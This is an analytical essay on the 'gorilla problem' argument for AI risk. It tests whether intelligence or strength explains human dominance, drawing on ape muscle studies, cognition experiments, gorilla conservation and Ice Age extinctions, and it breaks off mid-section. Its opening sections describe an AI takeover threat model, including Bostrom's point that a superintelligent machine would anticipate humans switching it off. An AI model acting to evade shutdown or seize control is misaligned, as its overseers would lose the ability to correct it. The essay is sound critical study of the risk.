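# Intelligence, Physical Strength and Dominance: The Argument from Human Supremacy to AI Risk

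## The argument from human dominance to AI risk

A gorilla is far stronger than a human, yet the survival of gorillas depends on human decisions, such as how much forest to clear, where to draw the boundary of a national park and how hard to pursue poachers. Gorillas can do almost nothing about these decisions. According to a common argument for taking the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) seriously, humans have this power over gorillas because humans are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than humans could come to have the same power over humans.

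The argument has two names. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses "the gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep control in a world with much more intelligent machines. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls it the "second species" argument, because AI could leave humanity as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Both names are recent, but the reasoning goes back to the nineteenth century.

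### From Darwin to the present

Darwin gave a classic statement of the claim that humans owe their position largely to their minds in *The Descent of Man, and Selection in Relation to Sex* (1871). He called man "the most dominant animal that has ever appeared on the earth" and wrote that humans had spread more widely than any other highly organised form of life, and that all others had yielded before them. He attributed this to their intellectual faculties, the social habits that lead them to help and defend one another, and the structure of their bodies.

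Darwin wrote that humans "mainly" owed their dominant position to intellect, which had produced language, weapons, traps, rafts and the use of fire. But he also warned against underrating the body, by which he meant the hand and the upright stance that frees it, not strength. Throwing a stone accurately takes a firm footing and fine coordination of hand, arm and shoulder, and the monkeys Darwin had watched could not do it.

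Darwin's contemporary the Duke of Argyll had objected that the human frame had evolved towards weakness and helplessness, which natural selection should have prevented. Darwin answered that intellect and mutual aid more than made up for the lack of strength, speed and natural weapons. He added that an animal like the gorilla, large and fierce enough to defend itself from all enemies, would probably never have become social, so it might have been "an immense advantage" to humans to descend from some weaker creature. On this view, strength affects whether a species becomes social, which makes it harder to credit human success to one cause.

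Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, applied the idea of human supremacy to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a half-satirical letter published in *The Press* of Christchurch on 13 June 1863. He argued that people were building their own successors as the dominant creatures on earth. Machines, he wrote, were developing much faster than animals or plants, and engineers kept giving them new powers of self-regulation, which would be to machines what intellect had been to humans. He predicted that man would eventually become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler expected comfortable domestication rather than extermination, because machines would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. He nonetheless called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

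Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, argued in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk of 15 May 1951, that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. He compared this with the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede humanity. He said people no longer worried about that possibility because they had lived with pigs and rats for so long without seeing their intelligence increase much. Turing thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he thought the species would feel greatly humbled.

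The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the gorilla its present role in the argument. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, and the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Humanity's fate could come to depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way. Oxford University Press, in its description of the book, connects intelligence to physical force by noting that human intelligence produced bulldozers and knives that outdo any animal's muscles or teeth. Bostrom also took up Turing's off switch. In a 2015 talk, quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), he asked why chimpanzees had never switched humanity off, though they had reasons to. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around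 them, and that a superintelligent machine would be much better at this.

Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), an essay based on his book *Human Compatible*, wrote of chimpanzees and other species that "survive only because we deign to allow it". A year later, Ngo developed the argument more carefully in *AGI safety from first principles*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of tasks that people can. Ngo argued that humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. He thought the simple version of the argument was plausible but vague, and replaced it with four claims: that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale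 goals, that their goals will conflict with human ones, and that they will gain control of humanity's future.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with dangerous AI, open their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with a chapter on intelligence titled "Humanity's Special Power". According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025), they argue that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, threatening human survival.

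As the argument has spread, its proponents have tended to leave out Darwin's second and third causes, social habits and bodily structure. A 2024 commentary in the Taipei Times, for example, attributes human domination of the world only to humans having "developed much bigger brains".

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Humans dominate other species: where human interests and theirs conflict, humans decide the outcome.
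2. The cause is superior intelligence, and not physical strength.
3. A group with greater intelligence than humans would have the same power over humans.
4. AI systems will have greater intelligence than humans.
5. The aims of those systems may conflict with human aims.

If all five premises hold, humans could lose the power to decide their own future. Authors differ on which premises to include. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, sets out a version with no separate premise about conflicting aims and infers the loss of most of the future's value directly from the arrival of a more capable "species". That inference seems too quick, because the first four premises also allow an outcome like Butler's, in which machines rule over people and treat them kindly.

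Premise 3, the step from human power over animals to machine power over humans, needs more support than premise 2 provides. Even if intelligence made the difference between humans and gorillas, it may have brought power only in combination with other human advantages, such as skilled hands, language and large cooperating groups. A being with more intelligence but without these advantages might gain little power. Returns to intelligence may also be large up to the human level and small beyond it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long analysis of the case for concern, Carlsmith (2021) ends up worried about AI but calls this argument suggestive and "far from airtight".

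### Intelligence and strength

Intelligence here means the ability to predict what actions will do and to choose those that reach a goal, across many kinds of situations. This definition follows *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The supplement defines intelligence by the work it does, which consists of prediction (expecting what will happen) and steering (bringing about one outcome rather than another), and compares it to an engine. A rocket motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both are engines because they turn other forms of energy into motion. Likewise, a brain and a computer program can both do the work of intelligence.

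The phrase "across many kinds of situation" excludes systems that excel in only one narrow domain, such as the chess program Stockfish, which steers a chess game better than any human, and the stock market, which predicts short-term share prices better than nearly any investor. Requiring breadth also answers an old joke against the argument, that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Russell lists the joke among objections that hardly merit refutation. AI Impacts takes it more seriously, because a calculator does beat every human at one cognitive task, so the argument needs some account of which abilities bring power.

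Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, makes the related argument that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, but that does not help the chimpanzees. Carlsmith similarly points out that houses differ in many ways, yet a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. These replies work when the gap is wide and one side is better at most things. They are weaker when rivals have different strengths, because there may be no overall ranking.

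Physical strength means the force, size and natural weapons of a body, without tools, so a rifle does not count towards a hunter's strength. It is harder to say whether the rifle counts towards the hunter's intelligence, because the hunter almost certainly could not have invented it.

### Three senses of dominance

"Dominance" can mean at least three things, and a species can have it in one sense and lack it in another.

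Dominance can mean winning a contest. A leopard that kills a chimpanzee wins one, and a gorilla would win a fight with an unarmed man. Darwin called humans the most dominant of animals, but in the same chapter he reported that tigers had depopulated districts of India.

Dominance can also mean the power to decide another group's fate when interests conflict. People exercise this power over horses and cattle without fighting them. They choose which animals breed, what they eat and when they die. A group can have this power over another group that it depends on. Butler's machines were to have it over people, even though they needed people as a farmer needs a herd.

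A third meaning of dominance is having the larger share of land, energy or living mass. Darwin appealed to something like it when he cited how widely humans had spread. But a large share is a poor sign of power over others. Cattle, for example, are numerous and live on every inhabited continent because people want them there.

"Dominance", without further qualification, means the power to decide another group's fate, which is the sense the argument about AI depends on. Dominance comes in degrees. People have driven many species to extinction, but Carlsmith notes that human control over the fate of other species still has limits. Difference alone does not produce dominance, since two species whose interests never meet do not dominate each other. AI Impacts observes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it is not clear that they have dominated moths in any sense.

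### The risk of circularity

Premise 2 is informative only if intelligence and dominance are different things. If we define intelligence as the ability to control one's surroundings, then "humans control other species because they are more intelligent" means "humans control other species because they are able to". This is true, and no fact about gorillas could count against it.

The same definition then creates a problem for premise 4. A machine that outscores people on every examination has not shown any intelligence under this definition, because a high score is not control. Showing that AI will be more intelligent than humans would require showing that it will control more than humans do, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The error is easy to miss when an author uses the wide meaning to explain the past and a narrower one, such as skill at reasoning tasks, to forecast the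 future.

Prediction avoids this problem because one can score it without asking who controls what. An astronomer can forecast an eclipse to the second without being able to prevent it. However, some scoring rules reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain is 80 per cent likely, and a judge awards points equal to the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. An honest forecast earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points on average, while a false claim of certainty earns 0.80. If the judge uses the logarithm of the probability instead, the expected score for a stated probability *q* is 0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log (1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is 0.8, the honest forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares favour the logarithmic rule also because it gives the same total whether a forecast is treated as one large question or several small ones.

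Circularity can return with steering, because how often someone reaches a goal depends on their means as well as their skill. If two generals are equally skilled, the one with the larger army will usually win, and an observer who inferred skill from victories alone would rank him higher. Measuring skill requires holding means constant, as chess does by giving both players the same pieces.

Carlsmith avoids the circularity in a different way. He defines "more intelligent" as better at such things as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and excludes broader notions such as "achieving objectives". One can test these abilities separately from power. But in his main text the list also includes cooperating, which Darwin treated as a separate cause, under social habits. If cooperation is part of intelligence, evidence that humans prevailed through cooperation cannot count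 against premise 2.

Animals and extinct humans cannot take tests, so researchers often use brain size to estimate their intelligence. Darwin connected the large human brain, relative to the body, with higher mental powers, but he also cautioned that nobody can accurately gauge the intellect of two animals by the volume of their skulls. Brain size is a rough measure of intelligence, but it is independent of dominance, so using it leaves open whether intelligence explains dominance.

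### The problem of a single case

Even with clear definitions, the argument rests on one example, because humans are the only species that holds this kind of power over so many others. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post whose author disclaims any expertise, calls the comparison of humans with chimpanzees "a sample size of 1" and looks for further cases. Chimpanzees live alongside leopards and lions, which kill them fairly often. The author knows of no general pattern in which smarter animals wipe out the less smart ones that threaten them, or in which the smartest animal in an area controls it. Carlsmith raises the same difficulty, noting that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

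One reply is that power comes only past a threshold, which humans have crossed and chimpanzees have not. Several commenters on the post place the threshold at cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that people pass on and improve over generations until no one person could have invented them. One commenter lends this some support by pointing out that *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old and farming only about 12,000, so people had neither farms nor cities for most of the species' history. Another answers that early members of the species already depended on methods of cooking and grinding food that had been passed down to them, which means the process began much earlier.

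A threshold would explain why mice have nothing to fear from chimpanzees, but it would also weaken the inference from human dominance to AI risk. If humans gained their power by crossing a threshold, a more intelligent being would gain similar power over humans only if there were another threshold higher up, and a single past crossing is no evidence of that. The post leaves open whether a second threshold exists.

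A single case also cannot show which of several causes that arose together produced the result. Humans differ from gorillas in intelligence, but also in language, hands, the size of their cooperating groups and the knowledge each generation inherits. Any of these differences, or some combination, could explain why humans prevailed. Separating them requires cases in which they vary independently, such as groups with equal brains but unequal knowledge, or a weaker force with greater skill. Nine cases offer comparisons of this kind, though some are far removed from the contest between species that the argument began with.

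| Case | Premises it tests | What it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | 1, 2 | What gives humans power over a much stronger animal |
| Extinct giant animals | 1, 2 | Whether people with simple weapons decided the fate of the largest land animals |
| Neanderthals | 2 | Whether intelligence explains why one kind of human outlasted another |
| Other animals | 2, 3 | Whether intelligence goes with dominance outside the human case |
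| Societies cut off from inherited knowledge | 2 | How much power people keep when they lose what earlier generations knew |
| The Spanish conquests | 2, 3 | Whether one group can subdue another without being more intelligent |
| Human leaders | 3 | Whether the most intelligent people hold the most power |
| Handicapped chess engines | 3 | How large a shortage of force superior play can overcome |
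| Present AI systems | 3, 4 | What a system without a body can do in the world |

None of the examples of animals or conquests bears on premise 5, that the aims of AI systems may conflict with those of people. Whether they conflict depends on how people build the systems, whereas Carlsmith remarks that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans.

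## Humans and gorillas

The comparison with gorillas assumes that they are much stronger than people but much less intelligent. Both assumptions are surely true, but most measurements of ape strength and intelligence come from chimpanzees, which are more common in laboratories and sanctuaries and more closely related to humans. Applying these measurements to gorillas takes some extrapolation.

### How strong apes are

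In 1943 Glen Finch of the Yale primate laboratory tested eight captive chimpanzees and found that an adult male pulled about as much as an adult man. Chimpanzees weigh less than men, so they were stronger for their size, but by much less than a factor of five. The common claim that a chimpanzee is five to eight times as strong as a human comes from earlier tests by the biologist John Bauman, according to the magazine Slate. In 1923 Bauman took a dynamometer, a device that measures pull, to the Bronx Zoo, where a former circus chimpanzee named Suzette pulled 1,260 pounds (about 570 kg). Three years later a male named Boma pulled 847 pounds with one hand. None of the college football players Bauman tested in South Dakota could pull more than 500 pounds with both hands.

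O'Neill, Umberger and colleagues (2017), in *Chimpanzee super strength and human skeletal muscle evolution*, reviewed tests made since the 1920s and estimated that chimpanzees are on average about 1.5 times as strong as humans of the same weight. Single muscle fibres from chimpanzees contracted with about the same force and speed as human fibres of the same type. Chimpanzees are stronger mainly because about 67 per cent of their muscle consists of fast-twitch fibres, which are powerful but tire quickly, while humans have a larger share of slow-twitch fibres, which are weaker but last longer. In a computer model that included both the mix of fibres and their length, chimpanzee muscle produced 1.35 times the maximum force and power of human muscle of similar size, which accounts for most of the advantage.

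Research on bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relatives, is consistent with this. In *A Comparison of the Force‐Velocity Relationship of Bonobo and Human Muscle Fibers*, Degens, Bobbert and Scholz (2025) compared 49 fibres from a female bonobo that had died of heart failure with 85 fibres from young men. Fibres of the same type produced about the same power per unit of volume in both species. One animal is a very small sample, but the result doesn't support the idea that apes have a superior kind of muscle.

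*Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes* reports a larger gap in strength. When 42 humans, 5 chimpanzees and 6 macaques pulled on adjustable weights, the humans were only about half as strong as the other primates. A commentary, *Jocks versus Geeks*, points out that the apparatus may have given some species better leverage, and that the animals, who were working for food, may have tried harder.

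There is some evidence about gorillas' muscles but little about their physical performance. *Human and African ape myosin heavy chain content* (Queeno, Reiser and colleagues, 2023) analysed 35 muscles from the pelvis and hind limbs of one western gorilla and combined the results with chimpanzee data. Humans had a larger share of slow fibres than the two African apes, by 31 per cent on average. Exercise, bed rest and spaceflight change the human share by less than 10 per cent, so training could not give a person an ape's mix of muscle fibres.

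If gorilla muscle performs like chimpanzee muscle, much of a gorilla's strength advantage over a person must come from size. A large male weighs over 150 kg, about twice as much as a man. Muscle force depends on the muscle's cross-section, which grows more slowly than weight, so doubling a body's weight multiplies its force by about 2^(2/3), or 1.6. Multiplying by 1.5 for the difference in muscle makes the gorilla about 2.4 times as strong as the man. This calculation leaves out the gorilla's teeth, and the true figure for strength could well be higher because gorillas carry so much of their muscle in the arms and shoulders.

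### What human bodies do better

Humans gave up some power but gained endurance. In UMass Amherst's *Chimpanzee ‘Super Strength’ and What it Might Mean in Human Muscle Evolution*, the biomechanist Brian Umberger, one of O'Neill's co-authors, suggests that early humans evolved their slow-twitch muscles for travelling long distances over ground. Humans also have longer thumbs relative to their fingers than apes do, so they can hold a small object firmly between thumb and fingertips, which helps in making and using tools.

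Humans are also far better at throwing. Other great apes often throw things, but according to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, they usually throw underarm, over short distances and with poor aim. Harvard University's *The Evolution of Throwing* (2013) reports that an adult male chimpanzee trained to throw reaches about 20 miles an hour, while children of twelve or thirteen in baseball leagues throw at 60 to 70 and professional pitchers at over 90. A ball's energy rises with the square of its speed, so the pitcher's ball carries about twenty times as much energy as the chimpanzee's, and the child's at least nine times as much.

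In *Elastic energy storage in the shoulder and the evolution of high-speed throwing* (2013), Roach, Venkadesan and colleagues studied how humans throw so fast by recording 20 trained men with infrared cameras as they threw baseballs at a target 10 metres away. The muscles that rotate the upper arm can supply at most half the power of that rotation, which is the fastest movement a human body makes. Much of the rest comes from elastic energy stored in the shoulder. When the thrower steps forward and turns the torso, the arm lags behind, stretching the tendons and ligaments around the shoulder, which then recoil and spin the arm forward. The researchers estimated that this stored energy does about 54 per cent of the work of the rotation. When they fitted the throwers with a brace that limited how far back the arm could turn, the ball flew about 8 per cent more slowly.

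The throwing mechanism depends on features that chimpanzees lack, including a tall, mobile waist and a shoulder joint that faces sideways rather than upwards. These features first appear together in *Homo erectus* about two million years ago, around when archaeologists see signs of more intensive hunting. Roach and colleagues conclude from this timing that hunting drove the evolution of throwing, but they acknowledge that some of the features probably evolved for other reasons and that hunter-gatherers today rarely kill prey by throwing. Still, a good throw lets a weak animal injure a strong one from out of reach, and it requires a particular kind of shoulder as well as a brain.

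None of these advantages is physical strength, so they are consistent with the claim that humans do not owe their position to strength. But they count against the stronger claim that humans owe it to intelligence alone.

### Small children and chimpanzees

Human brains are about three times the size of those of other great apes. The general intelligence hypothesis holds that the extra tissue improves every kind of thinking, including memory, learning speed, inference and planning. A rival, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, holds that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, which let each child absorb what its group already knows. Most of an adult's other abilities would then come from that learning.

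Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested the two against each other. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans living in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia, and to 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but had not started school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as the experimenter moved its container, judging which of two quantities was larger, or using a stick to reach something. The other six were social and involved copying a demonstrated solution, understanding a pointing gesture, following someone's gaze and working out what an experimenter was trying to do.

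| Average share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The children and the chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks. The chimpanzees did better at adding quantities and using the stick, while the children did better at several tasks that required judging causes. The children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social tasks. If humans just had greater general ability, the children should have done better on both sets of tasks, so Herrmann and colleagues took the results as evidence for the cultural hypothesis.

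This comparison warrants caution. The experimenter was always a human, so the children were reading the gestures of their own species and the apes those of another, although the apes had grown up in close contact with people. The children were also toddlers, while the chimpanzees averaged ten years old, and a general human advantage might only appear later in childhood. The tasks may also be too coarse to detect some real differences between chimpanzees and children. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that they scored largely comparably to the apes, despite having much smaller brains.

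### Memory for numbers

Chimpanzees have done better than people in at least one kind of memory test, which Russell probably had in mind when he granted that their short-term memory may exceed ours. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported on Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who had learned to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in order from memory. He succeeded on about 80 per cent of trials, compared with about 40 per cent for university students.

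But Ayumu, unlike the students, had practised for years. In 2009 the psychologists Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice on the task, and their accuracy rose to Ayumu's level. The original result therefore does not show that chimpanzees have better memories than humans.

The same uncertainty affects a later experiment without the memory element. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* compared four trained chimpanzees with human adults new to the task. Each had to touch four visible numerals in order. Ayumu and another chimpanzee, Cleo, responded in about 0.7 seconds whether the numerals had one digit or two. The humans took about 1 second for one-digit numerals and 1.5 seconds for two-digit ones. The other two chimpanzees slowed down on two-digit numerals much as the humans did. These experiments do show that a chimpanzee can learn an arbitrary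 order of written symbols and use it quickly, but humans invented the numerals and had to teach them to the chimpanzees.

### Solutions that build on one another

The ability to improve on what others have done may matter more than memory for gaining power over other species. Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested this ability in *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture* (2012). They gave a puzzle box with three levels to groups of three- and four-year-old children, groups of chimpanzees and groups of capuchin monkeys. The subjects had to open doors, push buttons and turn a dial. Each level required the solution to the one before and gave a better reward.

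Only 1 of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third level after 30 hours, the student newspaper Felix (2012) reported, and none of the capuchins had after 53 hours. The children had two and a half hours, and Dean and colleagues saw evidence of cumulative learning in five of their eight groups. In those five groups, according to Science News' *Kids flex cultural muscles*, at least two of the four or five children solved the third level and most of the others reached the second.

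The children who succeeded taught one another, copied one another and shared the stickers they earned as rewards. The apes and monkeys did not work together in this way. The one successful chimpanzee's solution did not spread to her companions. According to CBS News' *Why chimps didn't invent computers*, the researchers also trained some chimpanzees to open the box in front of others, but this did not seem to help either.

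Victoria Horner, who studies social learning in chimpanzees, doubted some of this. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, she asked whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for candy. She also thought the data showed that humans are much better than chimpanzees at cumulative culture, but didn't show that chimpanzees lack it entirely.

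Later work supports her on the second point. Scimex's *Chimps can learn to solve puzzles by watching each other* describes an experiment in which 66 chimpanzees failed for three months to open a puzzle box. The researchers then trained one animal from each of the two groups, and over the next three months 14 of the 66 learned to open the box after watching. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* reports that most chimpanzees that saw a better way of getting food kept to the method they knew, but most switched when the experimenters made the old method much less efficient. Chimpanzees can learn from others but rarely take up an improvement while the old way still works, so they would accumulate improvements very slowly.

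These experiments don't settle how much of the human advantage should be called intelligence. Teaching and copying help people predict the effects of actions, so they contribute to intelligence in the sense of prediction and steering. But they also pass on things that the user could not have invented, such as the hunter's rifle.

### Human power over gorillas today

Humans affect gorillas mainly by hunting them, clearing their forests, infecting them with diseases and protecting them. None of these requires a person to match a gorilla's strength. A hunter with a gun can kill a gorilla from beyond its reach, and doubling the gorilla's strength would change very little.

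Clearing a forest harms gorillas even if nobody intends to harm them. Farmers and loggers want the land or the timber, and the gorillas lose the plants they eat. Scott (2026), in *Endangered Mountain Gorillas See Rare Twin Birth in Congo’s Virunga Park*, reports that people moving farther into the forests increasingly confine mountain gorillas to higher ground, where conditions are harsher and food is harder to reach. The interests of humans and gorillas conflict, and humans decide the outcome, often without considering the gorillas.

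Disease harms gorillas in a different way. In Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), Ugandan wildlife official Joward Baluku counts infections from people among the biggest threats to mountain gorillas. A tourist with a cough can unknowingly infect a gorilla. The harm does not result from the tourist's intelligence or from anyone exercising the power to decide. People exercise that power when they choose whether to let tourists near the animals.

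Human control over gorillas is clearest in conservation, because humans can reverse the gorillas' decline as well as threaten them. In August 2026 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) published its first assessment of how far the eastern gorilla has recovered. Jessi Junker of Senckenberg, a German research institution, led the work. Senckenberg's release, *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), describes opposite trends in the two subspecies. Mountain gorillas fell below 620 in the 1980s and now number more than 1,000. Grauer's gorillas, which live only in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, have declined by about 60 per cent in some 20 years, to fewer than 7,000. Western gorillas, a separate species, are far more numerous.

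The usual figure for mountain gorillas, 1,063, is the sum of two counts. A count completed in 2018 found 459 in Uganda's Bwindi Impenetrable National Park, and one from 2015 found 604 in the Virunga Mountains, on the borders of Uganda, Rwanda and Congo. The Virunga population was 242 in 1981 and 480 in 2010, according to CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018). Baluku told Xinhua on 30 September 2026 that preliminary data from a new census showed further growth, but the final count was not yet out.

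The numbers for Grauer's gorillas are less certain. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *New Study Offers Hope for Critically Endangered Gorillas* reports that researchers raised their estimate from 3,800 to 6,800 after surveying areas they previously could not reach. The increase reflects better counting, not population growth.

Mountain gorillas have begun to recover because people organised and paid for conservation. Senckenberg credits park management, veterinary treatment, cooperation across borders and work with local communities. In Uganda, people living near the gorillas receive a share of tourism revenue, which gives them a reason to want the animals alive. The assessment concluded that if conservation stopped, Grauer's gorillas would probably decline rapidly and mountain gorillas could quickly lose their recent gains. Both are still far from full recovery. On a scale where 100 per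 cent means viable populations filling their ecological role throughout their former range, mountain gorillas score 25 per cent and Grauer's gorillas 15 per cent.

"Humans decide" is a simplification, however, because humans do not act as one group. Deutschlandfunk's *Wieder mehr Berggorillas* (2026) attributes the loss of Grauer's gorillas to poaching, habitat loss and armed conflict. Conservationists and officials want the gorillas to survive but cannot protect them everywhere during a war. Humans still dominate gorillas without acting together, because the fate of a gorilla group can depend on which humans control a particular valley, and no choice the gorillas make has a comparable effect on people.

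### Large brains came long before dominance

Hominins, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, roughly tripled their brain size over the last few million years, according to *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner*. But human control over the survival of gorillas is very recent. If greater intelligence were enough to give humans this power, they should have gained it much earlier, soon after their brains grew.

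| Approximate date | Development |
|---|---|
| 3 million years ago | Hominins walk upright, with brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's |
| 2 million years ago | *Homo erectus* has a larger brain and a shoulder suited to fast throwing |
| 200,000 years ago | *Homo sapiens* has a brain of about the modern size |
| 12,000 years ago | Some people begin to farm |
| Last 200 years | Firearms, commercial logging and rapid population growth put whole gorilla populations at risk |
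| 1980s | Fewer than 620 mountain gorillas remain |

Nobody can say exactly when this control began. People in central Africa probably killed gorillas with spears and nets long before they had guns, and farmers there have been clearing forest for thousands of years. But killing individual animals takes much less power than deciding whether a species survives. If humans gained that power about 200 years ago, they have had it for roughly 0.1 per cent of the time since *Homo sapiens* appeared. Even if it were as old as farming, the share would be only 6 per cent.

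Human brains did not grow over the last 12,000 years, but the number of people, how they organised themselves, and the tools and knowledge they inherited all changed. This rules out the simplest version of premise 2, in which a large brain is enough to give a species power over others.

The long delay before humans became dominant does not rule out intelligence as a deeper cause, because a steady process can produce a late and sudden result. If, for illustration, the stock of useful knowledge had doubled every 10,000 years since *Homo sapiens* appeared, then after 200,000 years it would have doubled 20 times, to about a million times its original size, and half of the total would date from the last 10,000 years. Growth would have looked very slow for most of that period and then rapid, although neither the brain nor the doubling time had changed. Real knowledge did not grow so regularly,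 and isolated groups could lose it.

Time alone cannot explain human power over gorillas either. Gorillas and chimpanzees have had at least as long as humans to develop technology, and neither has produced a spear-thrower. Something about human minds must have let knowledge build up, and the puzzle-box experiments suggest that it includes a readiness to teach and copy. On this reading, intelligence was necessary for human power over gorillas but acted through cumulative culture, with hands and large populations also helping.

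The delay would be shorter if some important mental ability, perhaps fully modern language, evolved later than the large brain. But people had spread from Africa to Australia by about 50,000 years ago, and their descendants everywhere have the same capacity for language, so the ability had probably evolved by then. That still leaves a delay of tens of thousands of years before humans could decide the fate of the gorillas.

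The delay may also be partly specific to gorillas, which live in dense forests that few people entered until recently. In open country, hunters with stone-tipped spears may have gained power over other large animals tens of thousands of years earlier.

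## Early human hunters and the largest animals

Mammoths, sabre-toothed cats and ground sloths weighing several tonnes were all alive when *Homo sapiens* began to spread out of Africa. Larger mammals were then more likely to die out than smaller ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if physical strength decided which species prevailed.

Researchers call large animals megafauna, usually those above about 45 kg, though some studies include everything above 10 kg. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 recent species of plant-eating land mammals averaging a tonne or more. Only 11 survived to the year 1000: three species of elephant, four species of rhinoceros, the hippopotamus, the giraffe and two large relatives of cattle. The last sabre-toothed cats, the dire wolf and several bear species also disappeared. Very few mammal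 species between 1 and 9 kg died out, and few plant or insect species did. No other wave of extinctions in the past 66 million years was so concentrated among large animals.

### Where and when the animals disappeared

The losses came at different times in different places. In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) mapped 177 extinct species weighing 10 kg or more across 229 areas, each about the size of a country or a US state. The table combines their figures with dates from Svenning and colleagues.

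| Region | Did other hominins live there before *Homo sapiens*? | Main period of losses | Extent of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Yes | Scattered | At most 13% of large species in any area |
| Europe and Asia | Yes, in most areas | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago | Low in southern Asia, high in western Europe |
| Australia | No | 60,000 to 40,000 years ago | Every land species of 50 kg or more |
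| North and South America | No | About 20,000 to 5,000 years ago | Up to 78% of large species, in Uruguay |
| New Zealand | No | About 600 years ago | The moas, giant flightless birds |

Sandom and colleagues sorted their areas into three groups: sub-Saharan Africa, where hominins evolved; the parts of Eurasia within reach of earlier hominins; and Australia, the Americas and Japan, where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive. This grouping alone accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in the share of species lost. They measured climate change by how much temperature and rainfall had changed since the coldest part of the last Ice Age, about 21,000 years ago, and how fast climate zones had moved across the land. The best combination of these measures accounted for 20 per cent of the variation. In a model that combined the human grouping with climate, climate made a difference only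 in Eurasia.

One explanation is that animals in Australia and the Americas had never met a hominin and did not recognise people as dangerous, while African animals had evolved alongside hunters. Another is that Africa had lost its most vulnerable species long before.

The 64 per cent figure is less decisive than it looks because the three groups nearly coincide with whole continents. Any other difference between continents that the climate measures miss is therefore counted as a human effect. *Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion* (2023) also found an "overriding impact" of *Homo sapiens*, but it came from the same research group at Aarhus University, so it is not a fully independent check.

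### The case for climate

The last Ice Age brought abrupt warm spells, long dry periods and finally the rapid melting of the ice sheets. Any of these could have shrunk the habitat of large animals, which need a lot of space and food. In North America the worst losses came when the climate was changing fast and people were arriving, so the two causes are hard to separate. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt argued in 2021 that the declines there followed climate change rather than human population growth. Sceptics also point out that archaeologists have found few sites where people killed these animals. Sandom and colleagues reply that such sites are no rarer than one would expect after so much time.

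The main difficulty for the climate explanation is that earlier, similar changes had not wiped out the large animals in this way. Ice sheets advanced and retreated repeatedly over the last million years, sometimes with more severe cooling than in the last cycle. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, and they vanished from both only in the last 10,000 years or so.

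The geography of the extinctions also fits poorly with climate change as the cause. California lost 21 of its large species, just over half, although its climate changed relatively little. Many of the extinct species could eat a wide range of plants, and most lived in temperate or tropical places, unlike woolly mammoths and woolly rhinoceroses, the famous victims of the warming that ended the Ice Age.

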